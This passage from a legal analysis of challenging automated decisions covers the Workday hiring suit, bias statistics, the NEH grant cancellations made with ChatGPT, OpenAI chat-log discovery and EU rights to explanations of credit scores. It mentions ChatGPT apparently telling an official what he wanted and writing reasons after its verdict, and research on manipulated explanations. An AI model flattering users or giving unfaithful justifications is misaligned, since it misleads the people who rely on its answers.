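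The employers were wrong by the court's own reasoning. If they own the data and can open their accounts, they control it, and a subpoena should reach it. They can still object that the search is too expensive or would expose private information. If an employer refuses, the plaintiffs normally have to enforce the subpoena in a court near that employer, so a case about one vendor's software can lead to dozens of small disputes around the country.

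The same contract would help Whitlock, the home-care applicant, because her opponent, the state agency, is the vendor's customer. If the agency owns everything in its account, it can't tell her that her summary and the logs belong to the vendor.

### What Workday did have to produce

Workday uses its own AI tools to hire staff, so Beeler ordered it to produce two kinds of workforce record. One is the EEO-1, a yearly report in which larger US employers count their staff by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. The other records concern the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks whether companies with federal contracts discriminate. She reasoned that the documents were relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities when it used the tools.

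EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for what the plaintiffs wanted. They count the people a company employs, so they don't show who applied or what score the software gave each applicant. They also leave out age and disability. If 4 per cent of Workday's engineers are Black, the report can't show whether 4 per cent or 15 per cent of the applicants were. The contractor records may be more useful if they include figures on applicants.

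Lin later struck out a claim that Workday was liable as the employer of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. The filings can still support the claim that Workday knew of a problem while acting as its customers' agent.

### Testing the outcomes without the model

A challenger who gets even basic applicant data can test for disparate impact without seeing the software. Suppose 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply to employers that use Candidate Skills Match, and the employers advance 120 of the older applicants and 200 of the younger ones. The selection rates are 12 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.60.

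US agencies normally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The guidelines containing this rule cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age, although lawyers and experts often use it in age cases. The gap is large by this measure.

The next step is to work out whether chance could explain the gap. If age made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's selection rate would be the combined one, 320 out of 2,000, or 16 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

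√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0164.

Dividing the observed difference of 0.08 by its standard error of 0.0164 gives a z-score of about 4.9. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in a million times. The Supreme Court has suggested that differences of more than two or three standard deviations should make a court suspicious.

The ratio measures the size of the gap between two groups' selection rates, while the z-score measures how unlikely the gap is to be due to chance. If employers advanced 6 of 50 older applicants and 10 of 50 younger ones, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the z-score would be only 1.1, and chance could easily explain the gap. With a million applicants in each group and rates of 19 and 20 per cent, the z-score would be about 18, although the ratio would be 0.95, which looks harmless. On a platform that handles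 hundreds of millions of applications, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance.

A z-score of 4.9 rules out luck but does not identify the cause. The same totals could arise with no age difference at all in any job:

| Job | Over 40: applied | Over 40: advanced | Younger: applied | Younger: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
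| Analyst | 900 | 90 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Warehouse worker | 100 | 30 (30%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The older applicants did worse overall only because more of them applied for the job that was harder to get. An expert can correct for this by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results. Correcting for qualifications is harder because hiring databases commonly leave out the experience and skills that managers weigh, as Borhani (2025) points out in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial*. He is warning about training an algorithm on such data, but the same gaps make it hard for an expert to show that two applicants were equally qualified.

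Even a gap between equally qualified people might come from the recruiters and not the software. The best way to separate the two is to compare the scores before any recruiter acted on them, for example the share of each group that Candidate Skills Match rated "strong" or "good". Failing that, an expert could compare the gap at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on. A gap that appeared only afterwards would point to the software, unless the employer had changed something else at the same time. Neither comparison needs the model, but both need the employer's records. Studies of other companies' software can't replace these comparisons. The Deep Dive cites a University of Washington study in which AI screening favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time, but the researchers had not tested Workday's tools.

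### The fight over certification

Whether the case can go ahead for everyone now depends on the same questions. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, 2026. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Both motions are scheduled for a hearing on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

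Workday's most damaging point is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained has no ages in it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the differences. If that is accurate, the plaintiffs have no outcome statistics for an age claim that 15,000 people joined. They might estimate ages from graduation years, where applicants gave them, but Workday would attack the estimates. In her May order Beeler reminded the parties that imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", so a rough estimate may be worth producing.

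The company also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday notes that people reported rejection or silence from both groups. This proves little either way, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. The customer list matters, though, because fewer than one in five of those employers had used a disputed feature.

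Workday adds that the features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and run on settings that each customer chooses, so a court would have to look at each job separately. When she certified the collective, Lin reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system has a disparate impact, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. She can keep that view if the plaintiffs show a similar gap across many employers that used the same feature. But if the gaps vary widely with the settings, the employers' choices may be the better explanation, and under the spreadsheet example Workday would not be responsible for them.

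### Whether bias tests should be privileged

Lawyers who defend companies have a serious argument for keeping bias tests privileged. A company that finds bias in its software can fix it, but applicants could use the test results as evidence against the company. If every test is open to discovery, a cautious company may decide not to test. Under the privilege, it can get frank legal advice and act on it, which may protect more applicants than a lawsuit years later would.

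But it is uncertain how far companies would cut back on testing without the privilege. They have other reasons to test, including customers who ask for proof and rules in some places that require audits of hiring tools. The privilege also doesn't require them to act on what they find. A vendor can learn that its software marks down older applicants, leave it unchanged, and truthfully tell the public that it tests for bias.

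Beeler thought the test data had probative value but was "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, as Favro reports, which weakens the objection that the privilege hides the best evidence. Real outcomes are better evidence because they show what happened to actual applicants on each employer's settings. But the control ruling kept the raw data on those outcomes from the plaintiffs, and the privilege ruling kept the curated data from them, so each ruling hurts them more than it would alone.

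US credit law has a compromise that would suit hiring better. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of certain tests of its own lending privileged, but only if it takes appropriate corrective action when a test shows that it probably broke the law. The privilege does not cover the test's method or ordinary loan files. A similar rule for hiring software would still reward companies that look for bias, but would no longer protect those that find it and do nothing.

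### The suit against Eightfold AI

Applicants can avoid most of these problems by suing over what a vendor failed to tell them instead of how its software treated different groups. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, brought a proposed class action in a California state court against Eightfold AI, another vendor of hiring software. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores them from zero to five on their likely success in a job. They argue that this makes it a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers companies that compile reports on people for employers as well as lenders.

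If the plaintiffs are right, an employer must tell an applicant in writing that it will get a report on her and must have her permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy. She can then dispute anything inaccurate, and the reporting company must normally investigate within 30 days. The plaintiffs say they received none of this. They don't have to prove that the scores were biased or wrong, so they don't need bias tests or other applicants' records. If the violations were wilful, the statute allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss.

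Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide. A court might conclude that a company processing an employer's own applications is only supplying software, much like the maker of Lin's spreadsheet. The federal consumer finance regulator said in 2024 that the Act could cover hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

The Act would also give applicants only partial access to their files, because a reporting company may leave out "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks for everything in their file. To see her score, an applicant would have to rely on the employer's duty to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her. The file would still help her find a wrong job title or a missing degree, but it would not help her show that the software scores people over 40 lower than everyone else.

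## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT: prompts and outputs as evidence

The Workday plaintiffs had to look for evidence held by a vendor, its lawyers and its customers. Scholars who lost US government grants in 2025 had an easier task, because an official had typed questions into ChatGPT and kept the answers in a spreadsheet. The scholars obtained the questions and answers from the government and needed nothing from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT is a modern language model, the case shows directly what prompts and outputs can prove.

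The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and public education. In early April 2025, holders of more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, received cancellation notices. Three scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued in New York on May 1. The Authors Guild and seven grant recipients followed with a class action, and the court joined the two cases.

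### The prompt and the spreadsheet

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff responded by rating every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and related topics. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the President's office. The judge in the case noted that neither man had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

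Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted each grant's short description with a standard prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. There were 1,162 descriptions, according to the list of filed exhibits in ACLS (2026).

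This wording made a "Yes" likely, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about 20 words, too few to weigh anything. The order of the answer also mattered. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it first works through the question in hidden text, it gives its verdict and then writes a reason for it.

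ChatGPT answered "Yes" for an edition of Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a museum pavilion for a whale skeleton. It did the same for a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust and another about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black Americans in Louisiana. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is plausible, since language models tend to agree with their users, but she cited no test of it. The loose question alone could explain many of the answers.

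The prompt in the record may also not have produced all of the answers. According to ACLS, the full prompt included an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The answer for a history of plastics in American cities began "This description highlights", ran to almost 180 characters and ended with the tag "#DEI", which the prompt had not requested. Perhaps ChatGPT ignored its instructions, or Fox changed the wording partway through. The original chats could show which happened, but the spreadsheet contains only pasted answers. The uncertainty made no difference here, but it would matter to a challenger who had to prove what caused a particular answer.

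In its final lists, DOGE marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and kept only about 40 awarded under President Biden. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were labelled DEI. That figure combines ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, and McMahon gives no separate count for ChatGPT. Roughly 400 other grants were cancelled without the label, so a "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. Because about 97 per cent of the grants were on the cancellation lists, ChatGPT's answers are better evidence of the officials' motives than of why one grant was cancelled and another kept.

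Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On April 1 he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent the notices under McDonald's name. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for cancelling it.

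### How the plaintiffs obtained the prompts

A court reviewing a federal agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency considered. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed that ChatGPT had been used. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record and allowed discovery. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and in January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another NEH official under oath.

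The spreadsheet recorded ChatGPT's answers, but only Fox could explain, in his testimony, what he had meant by the question and how he used the answers. When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race, he said no. He also agreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging the Colfax film, because the film was "focused on a singular race".

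The plaintiffs did not need evidence from OpenAI because Fox had written the prompt himself and pasted the answers into government files. OpenAI's confidential information, such as ChatGPT's weights and hidden instructions, had no bearing on what Fox had asked or why. Whitlock could also have demanded the prompt from the agency, without involving OpenAI, if her caseworker had pasted her file into ChatGPT.

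The plaintiffs were also lucky that Fox kept his spreadsheets. He, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app, and some of their messages were automatically deleted. The associations asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused. Under the federal rules, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. McMahon also found no harm, since the plaintiffs had proved their case without the messages. If the only copy of a prompt had disappeared, plaintiffs could probably show harm, and a judge could then order measures to repair it. They would still have to prove intent to get the presumption.

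### The three grounds of the ruling

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. She held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The ruling on authority hardly depended on ChatGPT. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council of private citizens, and gave DOGE no power over them. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon rejected this, relying on McDonald's "it's your decision" email, DOGE's rejection of his advice and the fact that Fox had sent the notices. The cancellations would still have been unauthorised if Fox had read every application carefully. This ground did depend on discovery. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had the emails and testimony,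 McMahon had found that they were not yet likely to win on it.

Under the First Amendment, the government may not withdraw a benefit because it disapproves of the recipient's views. It may choose the message when it pays others to speak for it, but McMahon held that NEH grants support the recipients' own speech. The government cited Supreme Court cases allowing it to fund some activities and not others. McMahon replied that Congress itself had set the limits in those cases, whereas here Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures. She found that the officials had cancelled grants because they associated the grants with DEI and, separately, because the Biden administration had awarded them.

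Fox's prompt was strong evidence of the first motive, since it concerned DEI and not the quality of the work. But the government admitted using DEI as a criterion, and McMahon had already thought the speech claim likely to succeed in July 2025, before she had the ChatGPT evidence. The second motive did not involve ChatGPT. The plaintiffs also did not have to prove that ChatGPT had misclassified anything. Officials violate the First Amendment even if they punish someone for a view she does not hold, so it did not matter whether Roman law had anything to do with DEI.

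Equal protection, which restricts the government from classifying people by traits such as race, religion or sex, was the ground that relied most on the ChatGPT evidence. McMahon found that in hundreds of answers such a trait was the only reason given for the label, as in "The book explores a Black-led project." She also pointed out that ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans but not a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. The government had to meet a very demanding test to justify such distinctions and, in her view, made no serious attempt to do so.

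The plaintiffs had other evidence for this claim. Before he met the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and his testimony about the Colfax film was explicit. The claim might therefore have succeeded without ChatGPT, though the plaintiffs would have had less evidence about each grant. This claim is also the most open to dispute, because the labels described the projects' subjects, not the race or sex of the grant holders.

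McMahon rejected the government's suggestion that any bias was ChatGPT's doing, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." Officials had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into their lists, so she treated the classifications as the government's own. Her reasoning helps anyone contesting a public decision made with a chatbot, although other courts need not follow it. It is easier to apply when officials wrote the prompt than when a vendor did.

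### Payment and appeals

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not order it to pay. People who want money owed under a federal contract must generally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Authors Guild (2026) told its members that they might need a separate lawsuit there. The government had argued that the whole dispute belonged there, citing two emergency Supreme Court orders from 2025 about other cancelled grants. McMahon held that those orders did not cover constitutional claims. The government's argument about the proper court may be its best on appeal, because the justices split in the second order and left it unclear which claims belong in which court.

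The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The government had 60 days to appeal. The timeline in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026) ends on the day of the ruling, so it does not show whether the government appealed.

The associations have appealed McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims about closed NEH programs and staff cuts, but that appeal does not concern the use of ChatGPT. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, scheduled argument for May 29, 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

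### What rerunning the prompt could show

Anyone can send Fox's prompt to ChatGPT today and see whether it still answers "Yes" for the Roman laws. Like a rerun of Whitlock's summary, this would be weak evidence of what happened at the time. A language model usually picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so a "Yes" in one run can be a "No" in the next. ChatGPT also runs on newer models now, and McMahon's opinion does not say which model Fox used. His account settings or earlier messages in the same chat could also have affected the answers.

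Suppose an expert could run the Roman-law description 100 times on the version of ChatGPT that Fox used. If 98 runs produced "Yes", the recorded answer was typical of the system. If 50 did, the label was close to random, which would support an argument that the process was arbitrary. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 3 per cent, because at that rate 100 runs would all produce "No" only about one time in 20. The expert should then ask whether Fox had used the prompt in the record. Results from a newer version would describe only that version.

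Rerunning the prompt is more useful for testing its wording than for reconstructing a particular answer. An expert could define DEI, remove "at all", allow longer answers and count how many of the 1,162 descriptions still got a "Yes". If the number fell from 900 to 200 on several models, including some from early 2025, the original wording probably caused most of the labels.

She could also test McMahon's comparison of the two veterans' projects, whose descriptions differed in more than the veterans' ancestry. She could use the method Rickman used on the London care records, changing only the words that identify the veterans as Chinese American, running both versions many times and comparing the rates.

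None of these tests could replace the spreadsheet, because the plaintiffs had to prove why officials cancelled the grants in April 2025. The government also can't write a better prompt during the lawsuit and use the new answers to defend the old decision, because courts judge a federal agency on the reasons it had at the time. Reruns would be much more informative if deployers kept logs designed for replaying runs.

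### When the vendor holds the logs

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in the same New York court, alleging that it used their articles to build its models without permission. They wanted users' chats to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. People contesting AI-assisted decisions about themselves often need the same kind of evidence, a vendor's record of what its system wrote.

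OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this made it break its privacy promises to people not involved in the lawsuit, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the two sides, though OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so it would not have preserved the logs of many employers and agencies.

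The publishers then asked to inspect 120 million chats, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it held. After agreeing to prepare the sample, OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats were irrelevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

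The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest in their chats, but answered that the sample was a tiny share of the total, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that a protective order would restrict who could read the rest. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, which Stein distinguished because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. Wang also reasoned that chats without any copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The safeguards reduce the risk to users, but someone who describes an unusual illness or a family dispute may still be recognisable without a name.

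A single challenger is unlikely to win an order of this size. Discovery must be proportional to the case, and the publishers' claims could be worth billions of dollars, while Whitlock is contesting 17 hours of care a week. OpenAI was also a defendant, and it had proposed the 20 million figure itself. In most disputes over a benefit or a job, the vendor is not a party to the case and can resist a subpoena as an undue burden.

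Whitlock also needs far less data. The publishers wanted a huge sample because copying may be rare. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced an article, 20 million chats would contain about 200 examples, and 400 chats would almost certainly contain none. Whitlock wants to know how often the vendor's summaries leave out falls. If they do so in 30 per cent of the files that record a fall, a random sample of 400 such files would usually give an estimate between 25.5 and 34.5 per cent.

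Her lawyer could therefore ask first for the log of her own run, and then for a few hundred other files and summaries with the names removed. The lawyer should write to the agency and the vendor as early as possible to ask them to preserve these records, because the vendor may otherwise delete its logs on schedule before a judge considers the request.

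## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: the European right to an explanation of a score

Most of the American challengers had to sue before they could find out how a score or label was produced. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand an explanation without suing, from both the company that calculated the score and the one that used it. On February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, ruled on what the explanation must contain.

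The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The check seems to have applied a formula to facts such as the customer's age and address, rather than using modern AI.

The customer, identified in the judgment as CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority. In October 2019 a court held that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought she had received enough information. She appealed to Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the city's administrative court, which referred the matter to the CJEU. The administrative court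 noted that the little information CK had received was probably untrue. According to Dun & Bradstreet, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract based on the company's own assessment.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. The right in Article 15 to an explanation of the logic is tied to such decisions. Credit agencies used to argue that they made no decisions and only supplied scores to the companies that did.

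The CJEU (2023) rejected that reply in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

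The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores. The Houston teachers had the same problem, because the deployer did not have the formula and the vendor had no duty to them. The CJEU closed the gap by placing the duty to explain on the agency.

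A challenger does not need to see the model to show that a deployer drew strongly on its score. For example, they could show that the deployer's staff rarely departed from the score.

### What the company must explain

The CJEU held in CK's case that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result, even if its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can give their side and contest the decision, as Article 22 entitles them to do.

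A company cannot satisfy the right to an explanation by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not learn from either why they were refused. This stops companies from overwhelming people with algebra, but it also means that companies need not disclose the formula at all. That is a loss for a challenger who has an expert. The Houston teachers, for example, wanted to recalculate their scores and could not have done so from a clear summary in plain language.

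The Vienna court's expert had asked for much more. He wanted the factors, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. To verify this information, he also wanted at least 100 other people's scores that the company had calculated by the same method around the same time. The company could instead let the court pick 25 or more of them for full documentation. If doubts remained, an expert would inspect the system itself.

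The CJEU did not adopt this list. It noted that people can already check their own data under the general right of access, and it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to her being refused. But it did not give her a way to verify the explanation.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. This is in camera review, and it has the same weakness as in American courts. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

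CK could therefore win on every point and learn only the reasons the company gives for refusing her. She might never see the formula, the weights, anyone else's score or the papers the authority read in private, and she would have no right to run the system on data she chose.

### A score with four factors

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. An invented lender's score shows how such a counterfactual explanation works and what it can leave out. The lender approves applicants with at least 15 points.

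| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Points | Change that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net monthly income | +2 per €100 | €1,800 | +36 | €2,100 |
| Years at current address | +3 per year | 4 | +12 | 6 years |
| Missed payments in three years | -15 each | 1 | -15 | None |
| Default rate in her postcode, from band 1 (low) to 5 | -8 per band | 3 | -24 | Band 2 |
| Total | | | 9 | |

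She is six points short. An extra €300 a month would add six points, and so would two more years at the same address. Without the missed payment she would have 24 points, and in a band 2 postcode she would have 17.

Which change is smallest depends on how the lender measures it. Her income has to rise by 17 per cent and her years at her address by 50 per cent, so the income change is smaller in percentage terms. But if applicants' incomes typically vary by €600 and their years at an address by five, the address change is smaller, because the two extra years are 0.4 of the typical difference in years, while the extra income is half of the typical difference in income. The law does not prescribe a measure, so the lender can choose.

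Suppose the lender writes, "You would have been approved with a net monthly income of €2,100." The statement is true and easy to understand, but it leaves out her postcode, which took more points off her score than any factor except her income added. Someone with the same record in a band 1 postcode would need only €1,300 a month. If the missed payment is a debt collector's mistake, the letter also draws her attention away from the one entry whose correction would have won her the loan. She could find that mistake by requesting a copy of her data, but the copy would not show how much her postcode lowered her score.

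A company can also build a model that makes its counterfactual explanations look fair. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data so that the explanations appeared to require similar changes from different groups. When they slightly altered a favoured person's data, the same method found a way to approval that required much less change, in some cases one-twentieth as much. An auditor who checked only the ordinary explanations would have missed this difference.

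### Why one person cannot detect a false explanation

The lender could also lie in its explanation. *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares a company that explains its own hidden model with a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his race but tells him that his shoes are wrong. The man cannot know whether better shoes would have got him in.

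The lender in the example could falsely claim to use only income, years at the address and missed payments, with a pass mark of 39. The applicant has 33 points under this formula, which is consistent with the refusal. The formula also correctly predicts that €300 more income would have been enough. It gives the right result for everybody in a band 3 postcode, because 39 is the real pass mark of 15 plus the 24 points that those applicants lose for where they live. She therefore could not discover that the formula is false by comparing results with her neighbours on the same street.

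She would need to find someone with the same income, record and years at an address, but in a band 1 postcode. The lender would approve that person, who scores 25 points under the real formula, even though the claimed formula would give them 33 points, short of its pass mark of 39. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. They show that a single explanation can never expose the lie, and that even someone who collects several is unlikely to find such a pair in practice.

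CK's case was an exception because Dun & Bradstreet's account contradicted the refusal. A more careful company would have given an account that fitted the refusal, which is why the Vienna expert's request for 100 other scores mattered. If a false formula gave the wrong score for one person in ten, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of them, while a sample of 25 would miss them all about 7 per cent of the time. However, the sample would have to be random, and the company would be supplying the list.

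People can collect some of this evidence themselves. The Austrian privacy group noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to the credit agency CRIF and evaluated more than 40,000 records of queries about them, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. An expert can search pooled records like these for people with similar data but different scores.

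All of this also applies to neural networks. A company can honestly produce a counterfactual by changing an entry and running the network again. Describing the principles the network "actually applied" is harder, because nobody wrote them down. A language model that has to explain a rejection may write its reason only after reaching the verdict, as ChatGPT did with the humanities grants, so the explanation can be false even if nobody lied.

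### How Austria has applied the ruling

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the agencies' methods would probably not be enough, that the explanation had to address the individual's own case, and that the agencies risked fines.

The Datenschutzbehörde applied that standard in September 2025 to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. In October 2023 a man had applied through an agent for an electricity and gas contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him and another refusing him on credit grounds. The supplier had obtained a score of 403 from KSV1870, on a scale where higher is worse, and it seems to have refused everyone with 400 or more (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

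KSV1870 had sent him a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial, since no other effect is possible. It ordered KSV1870 to explain, in terms an average person would understand, which of his data it used, what mathematical and statistical principles it applied, how much each item mattered and in which direction, and how the score could affect a contract. Under that order, the lender in the invented example would have to reveal how much the postcode mattered and in which direction. The authority also barred KSV1870 from scoring the man for automated decisions without his consent.

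After he complained, but before he got an explanation, KSV1870 reviewed his case by hand and cut his score from 403 to 337, which lowered his estimated risk of default from 3.53 to 1.98 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. He would apparently have passed with 337, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

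The authority also ordered the supplier to explain its decision, but held that the automatic refusal was lawful because it was necessary for entering into contracts. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that spending 30 minutes checking each one by hand would take about 18 full-time staff. The calculation is unconvincing because the supplier could have checked only the applications it was about to refuse. If those were one in ten, two staff would be enough. noyb (2025), which represented the man, noted that the decision was not final and expected an appeal.

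Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since made the right harder to use. In June 2026 it overturned a ruling that had ordered a credit agency to explain a man's score (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and the lower court thought it was enough that such scores could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court held that the man was entitled to the logic behind the score only if the score had played a decisive part in a specific decision that significantly affected him. It had reached the same view in three other rulings since December 2025.

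This follows from the wording of the GDPR, but in practice a shop may withdraw a payment option without telling the customer that a score was the reason. A challenger should therefore first ask the agency what data it holds and who received her score. She may do this whether or not there was an automated decision. She can then ask each recipient what it decided and keep any refusal, and only after that demand an explanation of the logic behind the score.

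Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on September 30, 2025 for sending boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications its software had rejected, datenschutz notizen reports. The CJEU may have to clarify the rules again, because a court has referred a further question to it about automated credit scoring under Article 22 (Kellner and Legath, 2025, *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*).

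### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The Austrian disputes were mostly about who had made the decision. In the Netherlands, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had to show that no human had really made the decisions they were challenging. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay were automated decisions and ordered the company to explain the main criteria and their role in the decisions. It rejected a similar claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud, because Uber told the court that its staff had reviewed each case.

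The Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the drivers on most of these points on April 4, 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts. It also required the companies to explain more than dismissals, including how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and the fraud scores Ola gave its drivers. Both companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court did not think this justified withholding the information altogether. In October 2023 the District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain the closures properly.

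The Uber ruling helps anyone who is told that a human made the final decision, because the court expected the company to prove that the human's part was real. A European Whitlock could rely on it to ask what her caseworker had done in those 50 seconds. If the caseworker had read the file and exercised judgment, the decision would not be solely automated. Whitlock would then have to argue under the SCHUFA ruling that the model's summary was itself the decision, but a summary is further from a decision than a credit score is.

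### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

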